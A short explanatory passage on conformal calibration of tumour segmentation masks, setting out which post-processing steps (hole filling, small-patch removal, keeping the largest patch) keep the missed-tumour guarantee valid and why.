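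Closing gaps and filling holes only adds pixels, so the missed share can't rise, and the user can do either after calibration without losing the guarantee. Deleting stray patches can remove real tumour, so it has to be part of the method before calibration. Deleting every patch below a fixed size keeps the sets nested, because patches only grow or merge as the cut-off falls. Keeping only the largest patch does not keep them nested, because a different patch can become the largest at a lower cut-off. If that patch is a false alarm, the loss jumps to 1.
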